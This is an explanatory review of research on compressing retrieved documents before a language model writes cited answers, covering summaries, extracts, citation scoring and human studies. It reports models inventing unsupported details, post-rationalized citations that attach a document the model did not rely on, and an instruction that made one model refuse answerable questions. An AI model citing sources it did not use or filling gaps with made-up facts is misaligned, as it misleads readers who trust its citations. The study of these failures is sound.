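# Do Summaries of Source Documents Keep the Facts That Cited Answers Need?

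## How an answer can cite a source the model read only in summary

An attributed answer is a reply from an AI system that cites documents meant to support its statements. Search assistants and research tools write such answers by retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the web or a private collection and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes a reply that cites the documents. A reader who doubts a figure can open the cited page and look for it.

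Many systems that cite sources shorten the documents before the answering model sees them, because long input costs more to process and models often use it badly. The model answers from the shortened text, but the citation still points to the original page, and a fact the reader wants to check may be in only one of them. Most direct measurements of this problem date from 2026 and were made on small or mid-sized models.

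### From search to citation

Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, published a complete system, with its prompts, in which a model cites web pages it has read only in summary. For each query, a search engine over billions of stored web pages returns 100 candidates. A small reranking model orders them by relevance and keeps ten. A larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, summarizes the ten pages and marks each piece of content with the identifier of its page, such as (#ab12). The answering model, a fine-tuned copy of that larger model, receives the question and the summary. It can request up to five further searches, each returning another summary. Then it writes a long answer and copies the identifiers onto its sentences.

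The answering model never sees a page, so if the summariser puts (#ab12) after a sentence that page #ab12 does not support, the answering model cannot check the citation against the page. The published citation error rate (6% of answers before fine-tuning, 9% after) counts badly formatted markers, so it would not include this error. In later searches, the summariser also receives the answering model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to integrate the new material into it, so its output can mix what the pages contain with what the system had already concluded.

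Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduces the pipeline to four steps: retrieve, compress, generate, evaluate. The compressor, whatever component does the second step, is hard to notice in some products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code that Claude does not receive the full text of most web pages. A separate model call reads the page and answers a question that Claude writes about it. Claude receives only this answer, which can omit anything outside the question. The search agent in *RE-TRAC* (2026) works similarly: GPT-4o-mini reads each page and returns a summary aimed at the agent's current goal. Other tools pass on the whole page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for developers who build on Claude, retrieves the full content, and in a newer version Claude can write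 code to filter it before it reaches the model's working context.

### Summaries, extracts and word deletion

Jha, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) sort text compressors into three families in *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference*. Abstractive compressors write a summary, a shorter text in the model's own words. Extractive compressors produce an extract, made of whole sentences or passages copied unaltered. Token pruning deletes individual words or word pieces that a scoring model rates as unimportant and keeps the rest in order. For all three, the compression ratio is the source's length divided by the shortened text's length, so a ratio of 6 means that a sixth of the length remains.

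Jha and colleagues also separate compressors that see the user's question from compressors that do not. Seeing the question lets a compressor keep what is relevant to it, rather than whatever might matter to anyone. But a poorly chosen question can cause the compressor to drop important facts. For example, an agent that asks only whether a project has funding may never learn that the funding had conditions.

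Copying passages from a source preserves their wording but can still leave out facts the answer needs. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tried both summaries and copied snippets, at a compression ratio of about 6 on one set of questions, and describe both as lossy. *Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) describes a failure specific to selecting text by score, which it calls referential dangling. In its example, the compressor keeps the subject of the question and the words of the answer but drops the sentence that connects them, which gives Tim DuBois's birthplace, so the answer can't be inferred from the remaining text even though it appears there. At one compression setting, this happened in 34 to 54% of the test questions that depend on such a connecting fact. As a hedge, some agents request both copied text and a summary, as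 in *G-ReAct* (2026), whose page-reading prompt asks for near-verbatim "evidence" and a rewritten "summary" in separate fields.

### An invented example

Suppose that a town council's minutes contain the following sentence. The council, the engineer and all the figures are invented.

> On 14 March 2025 the council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers, subject to a safety review led by the engineer Helen Marsh.

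A compressor turns the minutes into this summary:

> The council approved funding for flood barriers.

A resident now asks how much the council approved, when, and on what condition. The summary is accurate and short, but it includes none of these details.

The most obvious failure is omission. The summary leaves out the amount, the date, the condition and the engineer's name, and the answering model cannot recover them from the text it is given.

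A fact can also change between the source and the answer. The missing condition is a borderline case, because a summary that omits the safety review turns a conditional approval into an unconditional one. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found the same kind of change in answers that two models wrote from short reference texts. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. Such changes are hard to catch. Mohammadi labelled responses by hand, and these labels matched a judge model's on 28 of 30 items when the labelling scheme ignored added or strengthened claims. When the scheme included them, agreement fell to between 18 and 22 of 30.

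The remaining failure is that a summary keeps a fact but doesn't record its source. If a summary of five documents gives the right amount, date and condition but not which document they came from, the resident gets a correct answer but may have to search all five documents to check it. Whether a compressor records sources depends on how engineers build it. Mody's extractive compressor attached an identifier to every sentence it kept. RECOMP, a trained summariser, did not record where its text came from. Neither did the word-deletion tool LLMLingua-2 as Mody had set it up, although every word it kept came from a source.

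Losing the origin also makes mistakes harder to repair. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with notes that a model carries from one session to the next, which resemble document summaries. In one case, 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 should have come to $46, but a planted error had led to a total of $55. A note that kept only the $55 gave the model nothing to recalculate from, even after a correction named the faulty step. Four of the eight models then confidently repeated the wrong total, though they abstained when the note was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly declined to answer with either note. When Kwon made them fill in a field with no option to abstain, they entered the inherited wrong value 72 to 100% of the time, but never with an empty note.

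### Decline, guess, or cite anyway

The answering model has only the one-line summary from which to answer the three questions. It can decline to answer because the summary mentions funding but gives no amount, date or condition. That is the right response, but it is slightly odd from the resident's side because the cited document does contain the answer.

A model that has read only a summary can guess at what the summary leaves out. Mohammadi gave claude-haiku-4-5 and llama3.1:8b three-part questions with material that covered only some of the parts. Without instructions to stay within the material, the models made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts, respectively. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The study was a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, but the drop was large enough to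 leave little doubt that the instruction worked on those cases.

Text with parts missing may be a harder test. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) used compressors to delete parts of documents and gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct what was left. One question asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. With the name Mike Medavoy deleted, the passage still read fluently, and the model answered "Kevin Smith". Instructing the model to admit missing evidence made it too cautious. When 80% of the text survived, it refused about half of the questions it could have answered. Training worked better, reducing confident wrong answers on items with deleted evidence from 232 to 7, with no loss on the answerable ones. So Mohammadi's simple fix may not carry over to badly damaged text, at least for a model of that size and age.

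A model can also guess by denying that something exists. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on items added to the game *Minecraft* after the models' documents ended. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives, and the correct answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that its context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, made up 8. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and so gave 0 points. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at admitting that they lacked the answer. In the flood-barrier example, the equivalent of Qwen's reply would be "the council attached no conditions". This is probably the easiest error to make, because a summary that omits a condition looks exactly like a summary of an unconditional approval.

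The model can cite the minutes for any of these guesses, because it has their identifier, they cover the right subject, and the answer format calls for a citation. If the guess is £2 million, the citation is false, and a reader who checks the minutes will find the error. If the model produces £2.4 million from its training data, the minutes support the answer even though the model never read the relevant sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, in which the model answers from what it learned in training and attaches a document that fits. In their experiment, the model had not genuinely relied on the cited document for up to 57% of citations.

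### What counts as support

Attribution here means support by an identified source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that most later work builds on. The system must supply a statement *s* along with some identified passages *P*. The statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

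The statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until the context shows that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's month of release (November 1968) supports that statement, since the test allows simple inference. Attribution does not require the source to be correct. If the council's clerk wrote down the wrong amount, an answer that repeats it is still attributable to the minutes.

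In the flood-barrier case, "According to the minutes, the council approved £2.4 million" passes, but replacing "the minutes" with "the summary" makes it fail. The verdict depends on which text is used as *P*, and evaluators disagree about which it should be.

Gao and colleagues turned the definition into two scores for ALCE, their benchmark for cited answers. Let φ(premise, statement) be an entailment check, an automatic judgement that equals 1 if the premise is enough to establish the statement and 0 if not. For a statement $s_i$ with cited texts $C_i$:

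$$\text{recall}(s_i)=1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i)=1$$

In words, the statement has at least one citation, and its cited texts, joined together, entail it. For a single citation $c_{i,j}$ in $C_i$:

$$\text{precision}(c_{i,j})=1 \iff \text{recall}(s_i)=1 \ \text{ and } \ \big[\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i)=1 \ \text{ or } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}),\, s_i)=0\big]$$

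A citation gets credit if all the texts cited for a statement together support it, and the citation's own text either supports the statement alone or is needed for the others to support it. An answer's citation recall is the average score of its statements, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations.

Take three invented documents. A is the council's minutes. B is a news item reporting that the council approved funding for flood barriers in March 2025. C is a web page stating that the engineer Helen Marsh inspected the town's sea wall in 2019. The answer has two sentences:

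> The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers on 14 March 2025 (A, B). The approval depends on a safety review led by the engineer Helen Marsh, who inspected the town's sea wall in 2019 (A, C).

| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others suffice without it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, A | yes | no | 1 |
| Sentence 1, B | no | yes | 0 |
| Sentence 2, A | no | no | 1 |
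| Sentence 2, C | no | no | 1 |

Both sentences have recall 1, so citation recall is 1. Citation precision is 3/4. If a model had guessed £2 million in the first sentence, that sentence would have recall 0 and neither of its citations would count as precise. Recall would then be 1/2 and precision 2/4. The rule that a citation can be precise only if its sentence has recall 1 is easy to get wrong in code. Mody found that his program had skipped it, and adding it lowered the precision of answers from uncompressed text on one dataset from 0.56 to 0.51.

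The formula treats Document B as irrelevant even though it supports part of the sentence and a careful writer might well cite it, a flaw that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their automatic check agreed with human annotators on 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements, and about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were false alarms.

Neither citation recall nor citation precision measures what an answer leaves out. "The council approved funding for flood barriers (A)" has perfect recall and precision, but it doesn't give the resident an amount, date or condition. Gao and colleagues showed this by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the text contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% when ChatGPT answered from five passages.

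### Three views

One view is that systems should summarise their sources, because a good summary lets the answering model draw on more documents with less clutter, and this is worth the lost detail. Another is that the answering model should work from verbatim text, whole or in extracts, because any rewriting can drop or alter the facts that a reader will check. A third is that a model may rewrite the sources if each piece of the summary links to the source sentences behind it.

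## The case for summarising sources before answering

The arguments for summarising sources are that it reduces cost, removes distracting text and saves space. They are partly independent, because even a system with unlimited space might answer better from a page of notes than from forty web pages.

### Cost, distraction and coverage

*RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) cut the text that a model read for each question from about 660 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 36, with a small loss of accuracy. The summariser still had to read all 660 tokens, so this saved computation only because the summariser was much smaller than the answering model, with 775 million parameters against 20 billion. Summarising could save more for a research agent, which searches the web in many steps before writing a cited report. Whatever the agent reads usually stays in its context, so a long page adds computation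 to every later step.

Summarising sources with a large model can take more time than it saves. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave models of 8 to 12 billion parameters five Wikipedia pages per question. A model took about 9 seconds to begin answering from the full pages. When a much larger model first summarised each page for the question, one after another, the summarising alone took up to 59 seconds. Using summaries prepared in advance, without reference to the question, roughly halved the original 9-second wait.

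The same experiment measured how much extra pages distract a model. Qwen 3.5 9B got 87.6% of questions right when given only a page that contained the answer, and 81.3% when given the usual five pages, at least one of which contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B lost 4 points in the same comparison and Mistral Nemo 12B lost 11. A perfect summariser could recover those points.

Xu and colleagues estimated an even larger maximum gain. For each question, they gave the model only the retrieved sentence that helped it most. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was 60.2%, compared with 39.4% from five full documents. No real system could match this, because picking the sentence required knowing the answer, but it shows how much the surrounding text can reduce accuracy.

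Retrieving more passages also finds more of the expected answers. When Gao and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the questions in ASQA, part of their ALCE benchmark, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the expected short answers, the top 20 contained 70.3%, and the top 100 contained 78.4%. In 2023, ChatGPT's context window, the maximum text it could process at once, held only about five of these passages, so shortening them was the obvious way to fit in more.

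### How RECOMP trains a summariser

Most summarisers learn to keep what a human reader would find important. RECOMP's learns to write whatever helps another model produce the right output. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct output, $M$ the answering model and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ several summaries of the retrieved documents, which GPT-3.5 writes from different prompts. Each summary gets a score:

$$v_j=\log p_M(y \mid s_j, x)$$

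This score is the log of the probability that $M$ gives to the correct output after reading summary $s_j$. The summary with the highest score becomes the training target, unless $M$ does better with no summary, in which case the target is an empty text. A small model, T5-large, learns to reproduce these targets from the documents, so it can learn to return nothing when the documents are useless. The procedure for question answering is simpler. GPT-3.5 writes one summary per question, and Xu and colleagues discard the examples in which the summary does not help.

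On Natural Questions, Flan-UL2, the answering model, got 37.0% of questions right with these summaries, 39.4% with the full documents and 22.0% with no documents. On TriviaQA, it scored 58.7% with summaries and 62.4% with full documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, it scored 28.2% with summaries, 30.4% with whole sentences selected by another version of RECOMP, and 32.8% with full documents.

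Nothing in this training rewards a summary for being true to its source, or for keeping a date that a reader might check. In a small hand check, Xu and colleagues judged 67 to 83% of the trained model's summaries fully faithful, depending on the question set. The correct answer appeared in the five full documents for 57% of the Natural Questions items, but in the summaries for only 34%. It's impressive that accuracy fell by so little. But the model answered 37.0% of questions correctly, so for at least 3% of them it gave a right answer that the summary did not contain, presumably from its training data. That counts as a success for RECOMP, whereas in a cited answer the model would have to guess which document to cite. (When Mody added citations to a RECOMP-style system, their precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the source passages.)

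Summaries can also make distraction worse. When none of the five documents contained the correct answer, Flan-UL2 still copied an answer from them 81% of the time. It copied one from RECOMP's summaries only 39% of the time, but from GPT-3.5's summaries 85% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that a summary written for a question tends to contain sentences that look like an answer to it.

### Summaries in web research systems

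Many current research agents summarise a page when they open it, much as Claude Code does. In *UNIBROWSE* (2026), the agent sends a web address and a query to a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reads the page and returns a summary focused on the query. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, also has a second model summarise the pages it visits, according to *CORE* (2026). The page-reading tool in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a language model to answer specific questions about the page.

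A source can pass through more than one such step. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which reader agents extract information from pages, an aggregator combines their findings into "mini-reports", and a writer produces the final report. The system tracks document identifiers throughout so that the writer can build a bibliography.

An agent can summarise sources without a second model. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), an agent with 8 billion parameters scored about 2 points higher on average when it summarised pages itself than when it used separate summarisers, perhaps because training had adapted its summaries to what it needed.

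Not all agents receive summaries. Those in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) receive raw page content, and the document tool in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) returns only the first 4,096 tokens. Truncating is cruder than summarising because it drops a condition on the last page of a long contract, however important that condition is.

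### ALCE's test of summaries

ALCE tested in 2023 whether summaries help a model write cited answers. Its main model was an early ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so the scores are now history, but the design is still instructive. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three sets:

- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with several right answers. "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of 1776 or the treaty of 1783. Correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the response.
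- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. Correctness here is the share of the expected items that the response names, with five correct items earning full marks.
- ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. Correctness is the share of three claims, drawn from a reference answer, that the response supports.

ChatGPT answered from five full 100-word passages, ten summaries or ten snippets. It also wrote the summaries, and was told to use at most 50 words and try to keep important dates, numbers and names. For the snippets, it had to extract a useful span and resolve any unclear references. It might replace "he" with a name, for example, so the snippets were not strictly verbatim. On ASQA, the summaries and snippets were each roughly 17 words long. A further condition, INTERACT, let the model open the full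 passages behind the summaries or snippets.

| Question set | Text given to ChatGPT | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 5 full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ASQA | 10 summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| ASQA | 10 snippets | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| ASQA | 10 summaries, INTERACT | 39.1 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| QAMPARI | 5 full passages | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
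| QAMPARI | 10 summaries | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.7 |
| QAMPARI | 10 snippets | 24.5 | 22.9 | 24.9 |
| QAMPARI | 10 snippets, INTERACT | 21.9 | 21.9 | 23.4 |
| ELI5 | 5 full passages | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ELI5 | 10 summaries | 12.5 | 51.5 | 48.2 |
| ELI5 | 10 snippets | 14.3 | 50.4 | 45.0 |
| ELI5 | 10 snippets, INTERACT | 13.3 | 47.8 | 45.0 |

On ASQA, summaries made the answers more correct and the citations worse. The citation losses were much larger than the variation of about 1 or 2 points between repeated runs. Part of the gain in correctness may come from length, since the answers grew from 40 to 50 words on average and longer answers are more likely to include an expected phrase. On QAMPARI, every score rose. On ELI5, the changes were too small to interpret, because the citation scores from full passages varied by more than 4 points between runs.

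### Why the citations got worse

Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker citations to lossy compression. Whether that explanation can be right depends on which text the citations were checked against. According to the paper's appendix, the entailment check received each cited passage's title followed by its text. *run_eli5_eval.py*, another laboratory's adaptation of the scoring program, also loads each document's text field and has no option for a summary. So ALCE almost certainly scored citations against the full passages, even when ChatGPT had read only summaries.

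An answer that simply leaves out a detail lost in the summary, such as the safety review in the council minutes, still has perfect citation recall. The loss hurts citation scores only if something else goes wrong. The model may fill the gap from memory or misread a sentence that has lost its context. The summary may have changed a fact. Or the model may cite the wrong document, which seems more likely when it is choosing among ten short, similar texts.

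With full passages, citation precision was about 1 point below recall; with summaries, it was 7 points below. Surplus citations lower precision but not recall, so they, rather than invented facts, probably caused much of the decline in citation quality.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of summarising, because ChatGPT went from five full passages to ten summaries and discarded passages it judged irrelevant. A version of ChatGPT with a longer context window provides a rough check. When it went from five full passages to ten, its citation recall on ASQA fell from 76.2 to 75.3 and its precision from 76.5 to 75.0. Those drops are much smaller than the ones that came with summaries, so the number of passages is probably not the main cause of the larger drops. The test also favours summaries in one way, because ten full passages hardly improved that model's correctness (36.1 to 36.7).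 More sources may therefore have helped the original ChatGPT only because they were short.

On ASQA, snippets produced worse citations than summaries. They should have produced better ones if rewriting were the problem. The result fits with omission being the problem instead, because a single extracted span often leaves out context that a summary would include.

Results from other models are harder to reconcile with the idea that losing information hurts citations. Four open models with 13 to 33 billion parameters also answered ASQA questions, first from three full passages as a baseline and then from ten summaries. Citation recall rose for all four with summaries, from 36.2 to 45.5 for Oasst-33B and from 51.1 to 52.7 for Vicuna-13B, although the summaries had lost just as much information for these models. Vicuna's correctness rose from 31.9 to 43.2, level with ChatGPT's. Weak models may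 benefit more from simpler input than they suffer from the loss of detail.

That benefit did not extend to ELI5, where correctness and answer length both fell by about half for three of the four models when they were given summaries. These results contradict Gao and colleagues' claim that shorter text improves correctness universally.

The lossy-compression explanation is therefore plausible for ChatGPT on ASQA but unproven. ALCE did not include a cleaner test, which would give the same model the same ten passages in full and in summary.

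### Opening the full text

INTERACT was an attempt to get the benefits of summaries without losing facts. The model saw the short texts and could check up to three full passages at a time. It then had to write a sentence of the answer, a rule Gao and colleagues added because models tended to keep checking without answering. After that sentence, the full passages were removed from its context.

They concluded that INTERACT brought no improvement, and suggested that full passages offered limited benefit and that the models of the time were bad at interactive work. Their ASQA figures are a little more encouraging. Citation recall returned to 73.4, almost the same as with full passages, and precision recovered part of its loss. But correctness fell to 39.1, the lowest in the ASQA table, and answers shrank from 50 words to 34. The model may have cited better because it had the full text, or because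 its answers were shorter. On QAMPARI and ELI5, adding INTERACT to snippets lowered citation recall and did not improve precision.

Newer agents have revived the idea. In *ACM* (2026), an agent can compress its earlier work into a numbered summary and later use the number to query the original messages, which stay on disk. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) stores web pages in a workspace so the agent can return to them. Models trained to use tools over many steps should be much better at this than ChatGPT was in 2023.

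### What longer context windows changed

ALCE contained early evidence that saving space would become a weaker reason to summarise. GPT-4, whose window was twice as long as ChatGPT's, answered ASQA questions from 20 full passages. It scored 44.4 for correctness, 73.0 for citation recall and 76.5 for citation precision, all higher than ChatGPT with ten summaries. But the long-window version of ChatGPT gained nothing from 20 passages, which suggests that a model must also be able to use the extra text.

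By 2026, small models could read several full pages at once. The average Wikipedia page that Ross and colleagues retrieved was 3,851 tokens long and would have nearly filled ChatGPT's original context window. Their four models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, read five such pages together, with only the longest pages cut short. For three of the models, no summary or other rewritten form significantly beat the full pages. The best summaries came close at about 2% of the length. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 80.8% with summaries and 81.3% with full pages. Only Mistral Nemo, the model most distracted by irrelevant pages, clearly benefited from rewritten pages, gaining up to 4 points.

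Removing distraction didn't help more in that experiment because the summariser also removed useful material. With the full pages, Qwen got 88 questions wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory. Summaries reduced this to 78, but they also reduced the number of wrong answers that reading corrected, from 1,076 to 1,052. *Efficient Dynamic Clustering-Based Document Compression for Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small effect with GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, summaries lowered the score by 0.3 points when every document was relevant and raised it by 1.0 point when none was. If the summariser produced nothing useful, the system could fall back on the original documents, which gave more accurate answers in those cases.

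Context window space still matters for research agents, which may open dozens of pages in one run. *SimpleSearch-VL* notes that a single web page can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) warns that an agent that keeps everything it reads will soon exceed its window. In *ACM*, a full window ends the run at once. Problems can start before the window is full, since *QUEST* (Xie, 2026) argues that an agent attends less well to what matters as raw pages accumulate.

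Some agent experiments show large gains from shortening. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) compared ways of giving web pages to GPT-OSS-120B. Extracting only the content relevant to the agent's goal raised the model's score from 46.6 to 60.2 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 40.0 to 61.0 on the search test XBench. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was tested on BrowseComp, which asks for hard-to-find facts. It answered 37.5% of questions correctly when its page tool returned summaries, compared with 30.5% with snippets. These results support summarising much more strongly than anything in ALCE, but they measure whether the agent found the answer, not whether its citations support it.

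An agent can also free space without summarising. *Step 3.5 Flash* compared ways of handling an agent's accumulated history on 200 BrowseComp questions. Summarising the history gave 57.0% accuracy, while discarding it gave 66.0%. This tested compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier work, rather than page summaries. But an agent that discards its notes can at least reread the page.

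## The case for answering from verbatim text

A reader who doubts a quotation can search the cited page for its exact words. To check a paraphrase, the reader has to find the passage behind it and judge whether the rewording changed the meaning. Supporters of verbatim text conclude that a system should select passages without rewriting them, or read its sources in full.

Verbatim quotations in the answer help the reader directly. If the verbatim text is only in the answering model's input, the model may still reword it, but there is one fewer step at which a fact could change.

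### Choosing quotes before writing

Early systems of this kind learned from people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) browsed the web and cited passages from the pages it found, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with short quotes from Google Search results.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRONT, a training method that teaches a model to write a list of quotes, each with its document number, and then an answer that cites those documents. ChatGPT wrote the training examples' cited answers in response to real search queries. A filter removed uninformative or badly supported answers, leaving about 8,000, and ChatGPT picked out the passages that supported each statement. LLaMA-2 models learned to reproduce the quotes and the answer together.

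The trained models sometimes gave answers that didn't match their own quotes. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second round of training on pairs of answers to the same quotes. The models learned to prefer the answer that agreed with the quotes over a less consistent one from a weaker model.

On the ELI5 questions from ALCE, the 7-billion-parameter model had a citation F1 (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) of 41.2 when it learned to cite without quoting. Quoting first raised this to 46.2, and the second round raised it to 56.9, compared with 48.2 for ChatGPT. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the answer consistent with its quotes. The correctness score fell slightly, from 9.6 to 9.2.

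FRONT's quotes may not be real, because the model generates them word by word like any other text. When annotators checked samples, 6% of the quotes on ASQA and 14% on QAMPARI did not come from the cited document. A program can easily fix this by searching the document for each quote and rejecting any it doesn't find, but no test this simple exists for a paraphrase.

### A human study of quotation and free prose

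*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how much easier quotations are to check and how much less useful they are as answers. It used 480 questions: ordinary Google searches, searches asking for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and health questions. Thirty-one paid annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. The study also timed them as they judged whether the citations supported each sentence. No annotator checked citations for more than one version of the answer to the same question.

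GPT-4 first wrote a quoted answer, made mostly of word-for-word quotes from source snippets, and a program matched the quotes to the sources. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer in three increasingly free forms. The paraphrased version reworded the answer but kept all the information. The entailed version could drop information and draw conclusions but not add claims. The abstractive version could add new claims. The study compared these versions with the bare snippets, with answers from Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024, and with answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, to which a Google tool later added citations.

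| Form of answer | Average length in words | Sentences not fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Bare snippets | 236 | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% |
| Entailed | 33 | 14.8% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 23.8% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 56.5% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83.2% |

Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although the two contained the same information. They took up to three times as long to check sentences from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. Checking times also rose among sentences whose citations fully supported them, so bad citations don't explain the whole slowdown.

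The failures in quoted answers were also easier to see. Of the quoted sentences that lacked full support, 68% had no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In entailed answers, 67% of such sentences had citations that supported only part of the claim, which a reader can discover only by opening the source.

Perceived usefulness moved the other way. Worledge and colleagues report that it rose by up to 200% from snippets to free prose. That is the most a scale from 1 to 3 allows, so the exact figure is hard to take literally, but the reasons for the rise are clearer. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer described an Argentine director and a British one but didn't include the word "no", whereas the entailed answer did. Quoted answers for third-graders contained words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". When a quoted answer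 got less than the top rating for usefulness, its entailed version got the top rating about 90% of the time.

The systems with the worst citation results could choose citations after writing, so free prose isn't the only possible cause. Entailed answers, which GPT-4 wrote from quotes it had already selected, were short and useful, and their citations fully supported 85% of sentences. This is better evidence for selecting quotes before writing than for showing the reader only quotes. Worledge and colleagues still recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where a lawyer needs the original wording and will make their own argument.

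### How a sentence extractor works

Extractors apply the same principle to the model's input. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *EXIT*, built one that makes a separate decision about every sentence. A program splits each retrieved document into sentences. Gemma-2B, a small language model, receives the question, the whole document and one sentence from it, and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether the sentence provides evidence the answer needs. The sentence's score is

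$$r=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. EXIT keeps the sentences that score above 0.5 and joins them in their original order. It can score many sentences at once, whereas a summariser has to write one word at a time.

Hwang and colleagues tested EXIT on four question sets. Llama 3.1 8B got an average of 37.9% of answers exactly right from the extracts, 34.4% from the full documents, and between 34.1% and 34.4% from the summaries of three summarisers. Each question took 0.8 seconds with EXIT, including the time to answer, 1.0 with the full documents, and 8.4 with CompAct, a summariser with 7 billion parameters. When EXIT's classifier couldn't see the surrounding document, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 31.6% to 30.4%.

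In the flood-barrier example, an extractor that keeps the sentence from the minutes keeps all four of its details, even if the question is only about the amount. But if the clerk had put the safety review in a separate sentence, the extractor might well have dropped it.

In *EFFCOMP*, Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026) designed an extractor that considers sentences together. A reranker cuts 30 documents to ten. A small model then reads the question and all the remaining sentences in one pass and marks each one to keep or drop, so it can discard a relevant sentence that repeats another.

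The selector first learns to keep sentences that contain the correct answer. This teaches it to drop sentences that merely connect the question to the answer, so a second phase tries out different selections and gives each to an answering model, Gemma 2 9B. If $\tau$ is the fraction of the text kept, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of accuracy, the reward for a selection is

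$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\-(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Deleting more text raises the reward when the answer is correct and lowers it when the answer is wrong. Tungsununtham and colleagues excluded training questions that Gemma could answer without documents, which avoids rewarding extracts for answers that came from memory. However, an answer counts as correct if it contains a short reference answer. A sentence that gives a date or condition outside the reference answer adds length and usually doesn't raise the reward, so training encourages the selector to delete it.

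The second phase recovered many of the connecting sentences. On HotpotQA, the share of needed sentences that survived rose from 76% to 91%, but 9% were still missing. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 36.3% at a compression ratio of 39.5, compared with 34.6% from the raw documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires several facts per question, accuracy fell from 29.1% with the raw documents to 25.0% with the compressed text.

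Results with commercial models were mixed. On 500 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini scored 35.0% with extracts and 35.8% with raw documents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.0% with extracts and 28.0% with raw documents. Sonnet probably isn't worse than Gemma at reading the documents. Its low score with raw documents may come partly from refusals or different phrasing, because the scoring checks for the reference answer's exact words.

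### Copied sentences that mislead

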